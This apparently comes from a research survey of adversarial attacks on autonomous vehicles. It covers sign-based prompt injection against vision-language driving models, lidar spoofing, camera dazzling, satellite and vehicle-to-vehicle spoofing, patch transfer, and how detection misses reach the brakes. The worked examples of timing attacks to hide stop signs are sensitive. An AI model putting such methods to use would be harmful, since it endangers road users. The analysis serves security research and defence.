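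An instruction written on a sign resembles data because it is in a language that the model's designers also use to instruct it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone slips instructions into material that a model is only supposed to examine. But the instruction on a sign reaches the vehicle through its sensors, as light reflected from paper. Designers cannot solve the problem by having the vehicle ignore writing because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, road workers hold up signs to direct traffic, and a vehicle that cannot read them will struggle at roadworks.

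It is uncertain how far these results apply to cars. Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for driving. The robotic car's figures count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions. In a separate simulation that ran from picture to movement, a sign diverted a drone to an unsafe rooftop in 92 per cent of landings. This supports the idea that such commands can change what a machine does, but a hovering drone choosing between two roofs has a very different task from a car in traffic.

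### Lidar spoofing and dazzled cameras

In lidar spoofing, the attacker sends light into the sensor so that it reports points where nothing stands or loses the points that belong to a real object. The distances the lidar outputs are then wrong, even though it arguably recorded the scene faithfully, since the attacker's light did arrive. Spoofing is therefore signal injection, although the attacker may stand at the roadside and never touch the car.

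Until recently, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing only at close range and low speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) lists eight earlier physical studies, none of which involved a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h or an attack from more than 15 metres away. Electromagnetic interference, which disturbs a lidar without using light, was similarly limited. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), researchers used it to hide objects from the lidar on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. They succeeded in 83.5 per cent of 200 measurements, but only within 4 metres.

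Sato and colleagues then built a device that automatically tracks a car's lidar and aims at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private test road, they drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Even at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. Without an attack, it detected the pedestrian every time from 20 to 30 metres away.

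The results were weaker for a newer lidar that varies the timing of its pulses to recognise its own echoes. The attack still hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the success rate at 60 km/h was 50 per cent, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51 per cent of measurements at that distance even without an attack. The attack therefore had no visible effect just before the braking distance.

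People drove the car in those high-speed tests. Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h when the attack hid the car, and in a separate test at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The experiments show that an attacker can blind a lidar at road speed and that a blinded vehicle can crash, but no test showed both.

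Lidar spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by comparing the surrounding point cloud with a map or with earlier measurements. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports attacks on three widely used localization methods that produced position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane.

Mirrors are a borderline case. When a lidar pulse hits a mirror, it bounces to another object and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it reports a point behind the mirror where there may be nothing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) calls this mirror-based spoofing. It is closer to a scene-based attack than to signal injection, despite the false distance, because the attacker sends no signal to the lidar. The mirror is an ordinary object in the scene, and any similar lidar in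 the same position would make the same error. A glass building front can have this effect by accident. The paper's tests covered only low speeds, dry weather and one family of lidars, so the effect on a fast road is unknown.

Whether dazzling a camera counts as manipulating the scene or as signal injection depends partly on how much the light affects the image. A bright lamp at the roadside belongs to the scene, and a camera that records it as a bright spot has worked properly. If somebody aims a light at the lens until the picture turns white, the pixels no longer correspond to the road, and the attack becomes signal injection. Low sun can also turn the picture white without an attacker. Curran and colleagues distinguish crude attacks that obscure the surroundings from more skilled ones that add or remove particular objects. As of their 2024 paper, researchers had used infrared light, sound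 and electromagnetic interference to inject false signals into cameras, but had not shown that lasers could do this to cameras as they can to lidar.

### A sticker on the lens

A small sticker on a camera lens changes every picture the camera takes. This fits the no-software-access assumption, because the attacker needs no password and the altered light reaches the AI through the sensor channel. But the sticker is on the vehicle, not in the scene around it, so it would not affect the pictures taken by a car in the next lane.

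Many threat models exclude physical tampering with a sensor, such as putting a sticker on its lens. Burbano and colleagues, for instance, state that their attacker cannot physically contact the vehicle. An analyst can adopt the same restriction but should state it, because an attacker without software access could still touch a lens. Tampering is best listed separately, since the attacker needs a few undisturbed moments beside the car and the owner can remove the sticker. Mud on the lens is a naturally occurring counterpart, and BSI includes dirty sensors among the conditions that reliable driving systems have to handle.

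### Satellite signals and radio messages

A satellite navigation receiver measures when radio signals arrive, as a sensor would, but it also reads digital messages in those signals that state the time and the satellites' positions. An attacker who transmits false signals can corrupt either the timing measurements or the messages.

Researchers and regulators have classified attacks on satellite navigation differently. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, count the satellite receiver as a sensor, alongside cameras and lidar, and leave attacks on vehicle networks out of their survey. The discussion around UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which contains the international rules for approving vehicles' cyber security, has treated satellite navigation as a source of messages. SAE's proposal *UN R155* (2022) gives satellite-navigation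 messages and vehicle-to-vehicle messages as examples of what an impersonator might forge.

Whether satellite spoofing is classed as signal injection or as a forged message affects which defence an analyst expects to find, because a message can carry a signature. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, has a record of a UN working group's meeting in January 2023. According to that record, SAE's expert agreed that cryptographic authentication might be a good remedy for false satellite signals, but asked the group not to list it as an example before manufacturers had deployed it widely. An analyst should therefore list satellite spoofing in both categories, as signal injection where it corrupts the timing and as a forged message where it corrupts the content.

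False vehicle-to-vehicle messages are outside the sensor channel because they arrive as data through a digital interface. An attacker at the roadside could, without breaking into anything, transmit a message claiming that a car has stopped around the next bend, but no camera, lidar or radar would have measured that car. In a Sybil attack, one transmitter pretends to be many vehicles and could report a whole traffic jam. The UK's proposal *UN R155* (2026) would include spoofed messages and Sybil attacks in revised descriptions of the regulation's threats.

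### Direct and indirect attacks

Curran and colleagues divide attacks on perception into indirect attacks, which alter the environment, and direct attacks, which physically put a signal into the sensor or otherwise make it give false measurements. This division corresponds closely to the one between scene-based attacks and signal injection. A repainted road and a projected image are indirect, while lidar spoofing and electromagnetic interference are direct. A sticker on the lens would also be direct, because it manipulates the sensor.

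The split helps a designer decide where to look for a remedy. Against indirect attacks, Curran and colleagues mention training the network on altered examples. Against direct attacks, the designer may need different hardware, such as a filter or a shield. But the groups overlap, since two of the works they cite appear under both headings. One covers deceptive objects and lidar, and the other covers projected patches and infrared light, so the division works better for classifying individual attacks than whole papers.

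Other surveys define their scope differently. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers, separate physical attacks on sensor hardware from adversarial attacks that manipulate sensor data. They count image patches as a physical means of attack, so manipulating sensor data need not involve breaking into the vehicle's computer. They exclude driving systems built on large general-purpose models, so their survey doesn't cover the signs used to instruct a vision-language model. Khan, Islam and Hasan classify attacks by sensor, by the processing stage at which they act and by the medium the attacker uses. Because definitions differ, totals from different surveys may not be comparable.

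### Why BSI calls a projected sign an attack on the sensors

BSI uses "indirectly" in another sense. It describes traffic signs projected onto a building or shown on an electronic billboard as attacks on the vehicle's sensor technology that affect the AI indirectly. For Curran and colleagues, the same projection is an indirect attack because it changes the environment rather than the sensor.

BSI gives no explicit reason for its label, but its explanation suggests one. It observes that optical sensors pick up a projected sign just as they would a metal one. An adversarial example makes the network misclassify a sign, but a network that outputs "stop sign" for a projected stop sign has classified the image correctly. The network lacks only the information that there is no metal plate behind the image. From that point of view, the weakness lies in what the camera can measure, and it affects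 the AI only because the AI relies on the camera's output.

Nassi and colleagues place the fault in the models, which nobody had trained to tell real objects from fake ones. As evidence, they built a detector that uses only the camera's picture and judges an object by its light, context, surface and apparent depth. On their own test data, it recognised 99.4 per cent of phantoms without rejecting any real objects, though an attacker might find phantoms that get past it. Still, if software can tell phantoms from real signs using only the camera's pictures, those pictures must contain enough information to do so.

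A camera that records a projected sign is working properly, which favours treating the projection as a scene-based attack. BSI's advice fits this classification, since it calls for AI systems that use the context of a sign rather than for a different camera. An analyst who files projected signs under attacks on sensors may expect a lens filter or a self-test to stop them, but the camera would pass any self-test.

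### Worn signs, advertisements and graffiti

A scene that deceives a vehicle is an attack only if someone intended the deception. *bAdvertisement* mentions a Tesla that took a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt. The restaurant had lawfully put up the sign for its customers. The camera recorded the scene faithfully, nobody touched the car, and the input came through the sensors, so only the lack of intent distinguishes this case from an attack with a printed object. A sign whose paint has faded isn't an attack either, for the same reason. BSI treats damaged and dirty signs as part of normal operation, which a reliable system has to handle.

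An advertisement that contains an actual picture of a stop sign is a slightly different case, because the car would recognise the picture correctly and then wrongly obey it, as with a phantom. The advertisement is an attack if someone chose the picture and its position to stop passing cars, but an identical one meant only to sell driving lessons would be an ordinary road condition.

A manipulation counts as a scene-based attack if somebody intends it to make a vehicle's AI misread the scene or act wrongly on it. A teenager who sprays a name across a speed-limit sign acts deliberately but is not thinking about cars, so the graffiti does not count. Clothing that defeats object detectors is a less clear case. Curran and colleagues expect that people might wear it to escape surveillance by the cameras on autonomous vehicles. These wearers want the AI to miss them, but they don't want to be run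 over. Because the deception is deliberate, an analyst should count it as a scene-based attack, even though the wearer is the person most likely to be hurt.

The same alteration to a sign is equally dangerous whatever the intent behind it, but intent matters to the analyst because it determines which cases to expect. Von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, reports a BSI audit of a traffic-sign classifier that normally identified more than 99 per cent of signs correctly. The auditors tested it on 2,580 pictures and required at least 90 per cent accuracy under difficult conditions. The classifier failed both tests, with accuracy falling to 78.7 per cent in heavy rain and 21.4 per cent when the auditors altered the pictures in a deliberate attack. An attacker without software access cannot change the digital pictures as the auditors did, so a painted sign would probably have less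 effect. Still, the result for rain gave little indication of how badly the classifier would perform against someone looking for its weaknesses.

The table applies the four questions to each case.

| Case | Does the sensor record the scene faithfully? | Does the attacker touch the vehicle? | Sensing or data? | Deliberate? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or road surface | Yes | No | Sensing | Yes | Scene-based attack |
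| Printed patch or shaped object | Yes | No | Sensing | Yes | Scene-based attack |
| Camouflage on another vehicle | Yes | No | Sensing | Yes | Scene-based attack |
| Projected or displayed image | Yes | No | Sensing | Yes | Scene-based attack |
| Heat pattern | Yes, though the camera's processing may exaggerate it | No | Sensing | Yes | Scene-based attack |
| Readable text aimed at a driving model | Yes | No | Sensing | Yes | Scene-based attack |
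| Provocative driving | Yes | No | Sensing | Yes | In scope; an attack on the AI only if it misjudges the manoeuvre |
| Mirror facing a lidar | Disputed | No | Sensing | Yes | Border case, closer to a scene-based attack |
| Lidar spoofing | No | No | Sensing | Yes | Signal injection |
| Camera dazzling | No, once the light hides the scene | No | Sensing | Yes | Signal injection |
| Sticker on the lens | No | Yes | Sensing | Yes | Tampering with the sensor; needs no software access |
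| Satellite-navigation spoofing | No | No | Both | Yes | Signal injection and forged message |
| False vehicle-to-vehicle message | Does not apply | No | Data | Yes | Outside the sensor channel |
| Worn sign | Yes | No attacker | Sensing | No | Ordinary road condition |
| Lawful advertisement showing a stop sign | Yes | No attacker | Sensing | Not meant to deceive | Ordinary road condition |
| Graffiti without intent to deceive vehicles | Yes | No attacker | Sensing | Not meant to deceive | Ordinary road condition |

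## What an outside attacker knows and can optimise

In the school sign example, the attacker had to find an alteration that makes the car classify a 30 sign as 80. Testing paint on a public road and watching the passing cars would be slow and conspicuous, so most researchers assume that the attacker develops the alteration beforehand on a model that is available to study. Whether the attack works then depends on how closely that model resembles the one in the victim's car, and on how much of the alteration's effect survives printing, distance and weather.

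### Routes to the model

An outside attacker can learn about the victim's driving system most directly by studying the same kind of car. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) assumes an attacker who cannot hack the software interfaces or modify the victim's vehicle, but can obtain a car of the same model, drive it to collect data and reverse-engineer its driving system. This attacker has software access only to their own car. Whether an owner can extract the trained network depends on how well the manufacturer has protected the car's hardware.

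A cheaper option is to use public software such as Apollo or Autoware, whose models can stand in for the target's even if the target's own software is secret.

An attacker without the weights can also learn from a model's responses. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), the attacker sends images to the driving model and reads its answers. This requires a copy of the model or a service that runs it, because an outsider cannot submit test images to someone else's car. Watching the car from outside reveals much less, though the attacker in *Beyond Crash* can see when the victim turns too little and change the displayed image in response.

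Finally, the attacker can train a substitute model to do the same job and rely on transfer.

The attacker may also need to know the stretch of road where the attack will happen. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes an early attack on automated lane centring that used patches resembling dirt on the road. Every steering error changes the camera's next view, so the researchers needed images from positions the car had never been in. They generated these by computer from one ordinary recorded drive along the road.

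### Do researchers assume too much access?

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, object that the most common attacks on AI depend on unrealistic assumptions. They examined 14 published attacks for four requirements:

- Model parameters: they consider this access often unrealistic, because manufacturers guard their models.
- Model output: the attacker would need to own the target's recognition model in order to query it.
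- Direct input: the attacker would have to control the vehicle's internal network to alter the camera's pictures.
- Physical implementation: this is more realistic, but the attacker must know the victim's road and place the patch carefully, and the surroundings may still spoil the attack.

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) likewise criticises white-box patches because most real-world applications do not release their models. Marchiori and colleagues conclude that keeping model architectures closed mitigates several threats at every level of automation. They acknowledge that this is security by obscurity, but recommend it until effective defences exist.

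*Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker can buy or rent the victim's type of vehicle and reverse-engineer its perception. It cites earlier work on Tesla's Autopilot as evidence that this is feasible. If a manufacturer installs the same network in every car of a model, the attacker needs to reverse-engineer only one car, however many they want to deceive.

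The usefulness of extracting a network from one car depends on how many other cars share that network and for how long. A software update may replace it, and members of the public can ride in a Waymo robotaxi but cannot buy one to take apart. One successful extraction from a Tesla also doesn't prove that models can be extracted from every manufacturer's hardware. But a single leak can expose the network used by every car that shares it. Even without extracting the network, an owner can put altered signs in front of their own car and see how it responds, much as Nassi and colleagues did with projected images and a Tesla.

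The objection is strongest against studies that assume direct input, such as the experiment by Chen and colleagues. They attacked a detector that lists the objects in a picture one after another until it outputs an end marker. Their altered pictures made the end marker less likely, so the list grew longer and processing took up to 3 seconds instead of about 0.1. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in 3 seconds.

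The paper's threat model mentions a billboard or a roadside sticker, but its formula adds a small change that can fall anywhere in the camera's picture and is limited only in size. A billboard can't produce that change, so the simulation shows that such a detector can become dangerously slow, but not that a roadside object can slow it down.

### Transfer between driving models

Marchiori and colleagues accept that an attacker could compute an attack on a substitute model, but call this "not optimal" because simple manipulations of the input often work better. The defender gains little from this, since the attacker can use simple manipulations too. Whether a substitute is useful in practice depends partly on how well the attack transfers to the target, and the results of recent experiments vary widely.

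Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report some of the strongest attack transfer between models. In the CARLA simulator, they placed patches on roadside advertising panels and tested three driving systems built on vision-language models. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed ahead. The table shows how often the patch succeeded.

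| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for, and report rates of 73 to 91 per cent. By this definition, the LeapVAD patch should score slightly over 100 per cent on OmniDrive, but they list 85. They attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, which turn images into numbers for the language model, and group Dolphins with LeapVAD for this reason. The success rates support this only partly, because the LeapVAD patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. Each figure comes from only five simulated drives. The attacker had to query a model about 6,000 times for each patch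 but did not need the models' weights.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer in *Off the Rails*. They attacked four end-to-end planners that score a fixed list of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. They optimised a single pixel change on one planner, then applied it to the others. The change had almost no effect on planners from other families. Within the GTRS family, a change that cut the driving score of the planner it was optimised on from 0.87 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered another planner's score only from 0.86 to 0.78.

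The reported "attack success rate" for that weak transfer was still 100 per cent, because Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in the driving score as a success. A reader who saw only that figure would think the attack had transferred perfectly.

The patterned car described by Ju and colleagues shows the same weakness in a scene-based attack. On the detector used to design the pattern, the car's apparent position shifted by 0.43 to 0.68 metres by the last of three pictures. On other detectors the shift never exceeded 0.13 metres, and in one case it was 0.09 metres in the wrong direction. The pattern transferred better between an SUV and a sedan, with shifts of about 0.35 metres. An attacker could therefore reuse the pattern on a different car more easily than against a different detector, and the hard braking described earlier depends on knowing which detector the victim uses.

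*UniAda* (2026) also reports weak transfer between end-to-end driving models for all three attack methods it compares. Results for traffic signs fall in between. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches along the edges of signs succeeded against other classifiers in up to 74.0 per cent of cases, but most transferred poorly to one classifier with a different architecture.

These results suggest that transfer works best between models that share components. The GTRS planners prepare images in the same way and have the same backbone, the part of a network that first extracts features from the image. *Beyond Crash* tested a similar case to represent a car whose software had changed since the attacker obtained its model. The old and new models had the same type of backbone but different later layers. One new model followed all four of the attacker's routes to the end, while another completed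 two and covered 79 and 89 per cent of the others. A minor update may therefore not protect a car, although four routes are little evidence.

An attacker who doesn't know which model the target uses can also optimise against several models at once. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised on two detectors substantially weakened others not used in the design. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a secret model is safe, or that an attack that works on one public model will work on every car.

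### Changing pixels and changing the scene

Once the attacker has a model to work on, finding the best alteration is an optimisation problem. A pixel attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel } i$$

Here $x$ is the camera's picture as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the list of changes added to it. The model $f$ turns the altered picture into an output, $y$ is the correct output ("30" at the school), and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct one. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps each change $\delta_i$ too small to notice, and the altered values must stay between 0 and 1. Bouzidi and colleagues allow changes of about three per cent of the range. They describe this attacker as someone who intercepts the camera feed, and intercepting it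 requires software access.

A scene attack solves a different problem:

$$\max_{s\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(c(s,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker now chooses a physical change $s$, such as a sticker, from the set $S$ of changes they can make. Each $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, including viewpoint, distance and lighting, and $T$ describes how often each set occurs. The camera produces the picture $c(s,t)$ when $s$ is in the scene under conditions $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those conditions. $L$, $f$ and $y$ mean the same as before.

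Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this averaging in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) and called it expectation over transformation. Researchers estimate the average from random samples because they cannot compute it over every possible view. When Ju and colleagues left out the averaging, the final shift of the patterned car fell from 0.68 to 0.43 metres.

A sticker with a high average success rate can still fail consistently in some conditions. If it rains in a tenth of the conditions in $T$, a sticker that always works in dry weather and never in rain succeeds 90 per cent of the time. *Beyond Crash* optimises for difficult conditions instead, searching for backgrounds and weather that weaken the image and then adjusting the image to withstand them. Both methods depend on the conditions the attacker thought to include. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, varied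 brightness by only 10 per cent in either direction when designing their patches, far less than the difference between noon and dusk.

Scene attacks and pixel attacks are limited in different ways. A pixel attacker can change the whole picture, but only slightly, whereas someone with a sticker can change a small area as strongly as they like. The toy classifier in the first section started at −3, and shifting all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 added 5. If a square sign 60 centimetres wide fills the picture, a square sticker 10 centimetres wide covers one thirty-sixth of it, or about 278 pixels. Changing each of these by 0.5 in the harmful direction adds 278 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 7, so the classifier again outputs "80".

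This calculation assumes that the attacker controls each of the 278 pixels separately. From further away, the sticker covers fewer pixels, and neighbouring details blur together. If some of those details were meant to raise pixel values and others to lower them, their effects largely cancel out.

### What limits the physical change

Printing is one limit on the feasible set $S$. A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and it may blur fine detail. Ju and colleagues therefore penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring points when designing their pattern. Fernandez and colleagues keep colour values within the normal range for digital images and treat this as a guarantee that a patch can be printed. The guarantee is weak because every ordinary digital image falls within that range, including images with colours that no printer can match. *Transferable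 Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports a more direct test, in which the attack still worked after researchers printed the altered images and photographed them again.

The viewing angle also changes as the car moves. Most designers try to make a pattern work from every angle, but Ju and colleagues use the changing angle to create the illusion of movement. Their attack was stronger when the angle varied more and when the patterned car was closer, brighter and moving at a speed similar to the victim's.

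The camera and the software behind it then alter the colours and detail. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), an earlier study of patches displayed on a car, includes this colour change in its model of the attack. Resizing the image can also remove fine patterns. One of the planners Bouzidi and colleagues tested uses images half as wide and half as high as the others do, so a fine pattern can survive in one system and vanish in another. They give this as one reason their attack did not transfer.

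A pattern that works well in normal conditions can fail in heavy rain or low sun. *Beyond Crash* tested the rear-screen attack on a simulated route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim followed the whole route in 11. Heavy rain blurred the image in two of the three failures. In the third, low sun reflected off the back of the attacker's car and changed the image's colours, even though the victim's camera had a clear view of it.

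The attacker usually also wants people to overlook the change, which rules out many patterns that would make the model err. The dirty road patches had to look like ordinary dirt to human drivers. Fernandez and colleagues restrict their attacker to existing advertising panels, where a strange picture attracts less attention. But these panels are fixed in place, so the attacker cannot choose the most effective position.

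### The sign from 60 metres to 20

A little geometry shows how demanding these limits are. An object's width in the picture, in pixels, is approximately

$$w = \frac{F \times W}{Z}$$

where $W$ is its real width, $Z$ is its distance from the camera, and $F$ is the focal length in pixels, which describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Take a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a speed-limit sign 0.6 metres wide and a sticker 10 centimetres wide.

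| Distance | Width of sign | Width of sticker | Width of a detail that fills one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 pixels | about 3 pixels | 3 cm |
| 40 m | 30 pixels | 5 pixels | 2 cm |
| 20 m | 60 pixels | 10 pixels | 1 cm |

At 60 metres, a square sticker covers only about 11 pixels, so the camera records little more than a coloured smudge. At 20 metres it covers 100 pixels, and previously invisible details begin to affect the classifier. The sticker must therefore work both as a smudge and as its details become visible. Details much finer than a centimetre contribute almost nothing over the whole approach.

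The viewing angle matters little for this sign. If it stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and faces along the road, the camera sees it at an angle of about 3 degrees from 60 metres away and 9 degrees from 20 metres, so its apparent width shrinks by about one per cent. A patch on the road is much harder to see. In the image from a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, a one-metre length of road fills about 7 rows of pixels at 20 metres and less than one at 60. A road patch therefore has to be long or take effect when the car is already close.

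At 50 km/h, a car takes about 2.9 seconds to go from 60 metres to 20 metres from the sign, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 86 frames in that time. It records half of these from more than 40 metres away, where the sign is less than 30 pixels wide. If a sticker works only within 30 metres, the classifier still has about 65 frames in which it can classify the sign correctly.

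The number of frames the attacker must control depends on how the car uses them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign until the car reaches it. To hide a sign from such a system, the attack must succeed whenever a detection could be stored. Suppose a detection could be stored from any of the 86 frames, and the attack has an independent 95 per cent chance of working in each. The chance that it works in all 86 is 0.95 to the power of 86, or about 1 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance may be considerably higher.

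The same memory may help an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, since a brief detection could be enough. To make a 30 sign read as 80, the attacker has to keep the car from registering the 30 and also make it register the 80.

Published tests often cover easier conditions than this approach. Bouzidi and colleagues placed their simulated patches on vehicles only 5 to 10 metres away and excluded any that appeared smaller than 50 pixels. Fernandez and colleagues followed a whole approach but examined only two frames a second. Their transferred patches produced the intended error in 64.7 to 79.4 per cent of those frames.

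## When a perception error changes how the vehicle drives

An attack succeeds at the component level if it makes one model err, such as a patch that makes a detector miss a pedestrian in 70 per cent of frames. It succeeds at the system level only if the vehicle then drives wrongly, for example by hitting the pedestrian, leaving its lane or braking for no reason. Detection is followed by tracking, prediction, planning and control, and the error can disappear or grow at each stage.

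### From the detector to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing 60 metres ahead, and the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame. The tracker has followed the pedestrian through earlier frames, so it estimates their current position and keeps them on the list of objects. The planner receives much the same list as before, so the error does not reach the planner. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, trackers typically keep an undetected object for at most three seconds. The car travels 42 metres in that time.

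If the detector misses the pedestrian for longer than the tracker allows, the tracker removes the pedestrian from its list of objects. The planner and all the later modules then work from a list that shows an empty road, so the vehicle does not brake for them.

Prediction can enlarge an error in position, because it estimates where an object is going from how it has moved. Suppose perception places a parked van 20 centimetres closer to the car's lane than it is. The van still appears parked if that error stays constant, but if the error grows by 20 centimetres every half second, the van appears to move sideways at 0.4 metres per second, and its predicted position three seconds ahead is another 1.2 metres towards the lane.

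Whether a perception error matters depends on the vehicle's current plan. A car that is already stopping for a red light will stop whether or not it detects the pedestrian on the crossing. But planners also work with limits, such as a minimum gap to other vehicles, and a small error near a limit can determine whether the car drives on or brakes hard.

The car's inertia smooths out brief mistakes. A car travelling at 50 km/h and pointing one degree away from its lane drifts 8 millimetres sideways in a thirtieth of a second, and 24 centimetres in a full second. The drift also changes what the camera sees next. The car may correct itself, or the new view may cause another steering error in the same direction, adding to the drift.

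### Ten misses in a row

The effect of an attack depends heavily on the tracker. Suppose the tracker deletes an object after ten consecutive misses, which take a third of a second at 30 frames per second. Suppose also that an attack makes the detector miss the object in each frame with probability 0.7, independently of the other frames. The probability that the detector misses the object in all ten of a given set of frames is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 0.028.

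That seems to favour the defender. But a car at 50 km/h records about 86 frames as it approaches an object from 60 metres to 20, and ten misses in a row can begin at any of the first 77. Let $P_n$ be the probability that at least one run of ten misses has occurred by frame $n$. It is zero before frame 10, and $P_{10}=0.7^{10}$. After that,

$$P_n = P_{n-1} + (1-P_{n-11})\times 0.3\times 0.7^{10}$$

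The added term is the probability that the first run of ten ends exactly at frame $n$. This requires that the detector found the object in the frame just before the run, which has probability 0.3, and that there was no earlier run. The formula gives a probability of 0.113 after 20 frames, 0.330 after 50 and 0.521 after 86. Within 86 frames, the attack is therefore more likely than not to hide the object for ten frames in a row, even though it almost never hides it throughout any given ten frames.

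Neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's misses are not independent. If the detector misses the object in the next frame with probability 0.9 after a miss and 0.233 after a detection, the overall miss rate is still 70 per cent, but the misses come in longer stretches. In the extreme case, all 86 frames are so alike that the attack works in every one or in none. The last column gives the chance that the detector never finds the object.

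| Relation between frames | Ten given frames all missed | Ten misses in a row somewhere in 86 frames | All 86 frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 52% | About 5 in 100 trillion |
| A miss makes another miss likely | 27% | 99% | 0.009% |
| All alike | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Moderate correlation makes a run of ten misses almost certain, while complete correlation brings the probability back down to 70 per cent. Correlation always helps an attacker who wants to hide the object throughout. The 70 per cent miss rate alone isn't enough to determine which of these cases applies.

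Losing the object once does not by itself cause a crash. If the detector finds the object in only 30 per cent of frames, and frames are independent, it finds it again after about three more frames on average. But the tracker may take longer to accept it as a new object. If the tracker requires three detections in a row to keep out false alarms, acceptance takes about 51 frames on average, which is 1.7 seconds, or 24 metres at 50 km/h. A rule that protects the car from phantom objects can therefore also help an attacker hide a real one.

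### What different tests can show

In an open-loop test, the system's decisions do not affect its later input. Researchers might alter the images in a recorded drive and check the driving plan the system produces. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move the vehicle, so an early mistake changes all the later input. Researchers can run either kind in software or with a physical vehicle, and readers can easily mistake a test "on a real car" for one in which the car drove wrongly.

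*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-loop test on an Audi Q8. As the car drove through three junctions, models used live data to predict the path it should take, but the researchers did not let these predictions control it. Without an attack, the average error was below 0.08 metres, but under the strongest attack the predicted end point was up to about 8 metres off. The attack also changed the 97 numbers that described the car's movement, its lane and nearby objects, which an attacker could do only with software access.

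| Test | What a successful attack shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, recorded drive | The altered input changes the model's output or the plan | Whether the car would recover or the error would build up |
| Open-loop, real car | The same, with live sensors and timing | The same |
| Closed-loop, simulator | The error can make this software crash or leave its lane in the simulated world | Whether real printing, cameras, tyres and traffic behave as the simulator assumes |
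| Closed-loop, small robot | Real light and a real camera can turn the error into movement | Whether a full-size car with more sensors reacts in the same way |
| Commercial car, closed site | A product on sale gives the wrong response | Other products, speeds and weather, and any response the test did not measure |
| Public road | A vehicle gives the wrong response in ordinary traffic | How often the same thing would happen elsewhere |

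A failed attack is equally limited evidence. If a pattern has no effect in a simulator, that may be because the simulator renders it poorly.

### Hiding objects from a complete driving system

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) is an early test of whether attacks on detectors still affect driving once tracking, planning and control are included. The researchers applied three published attacks, meant to make objects such as stop signs disappear, to four widely used detectors and judged the attacks by outcomes such as collisions. According to a summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, even attacks that made the detector miss an object more than 70 per cent of the time could fail to affect the driving.

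According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the 2023 researchers' explanation was that the designers of the attacks had neglected the vehicle's physical properties, such as how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors are mounted.

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and about 12 metres if it brakes hard, at 8 m/s². A sticker that hides a stop sign only within 20 metres fails because the car has already detected the sign and begun to slow down. Hiding the sign only beyond 20 metres also fails, because the car can still stop by braking harder. To make the car drive past the sign, the attacker has to keep it hidden until the car is less than about 12 metres away, and needs to know the car's braking ability to calculate that distance.

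The researchers then designed an attack, SysAdv, that took these properties into account. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that it improved the success rate by about 70 per cent. So when an attack designed only for the detector does no harm, that is weak evidence that the car is safe from someone who has studied the whole system.

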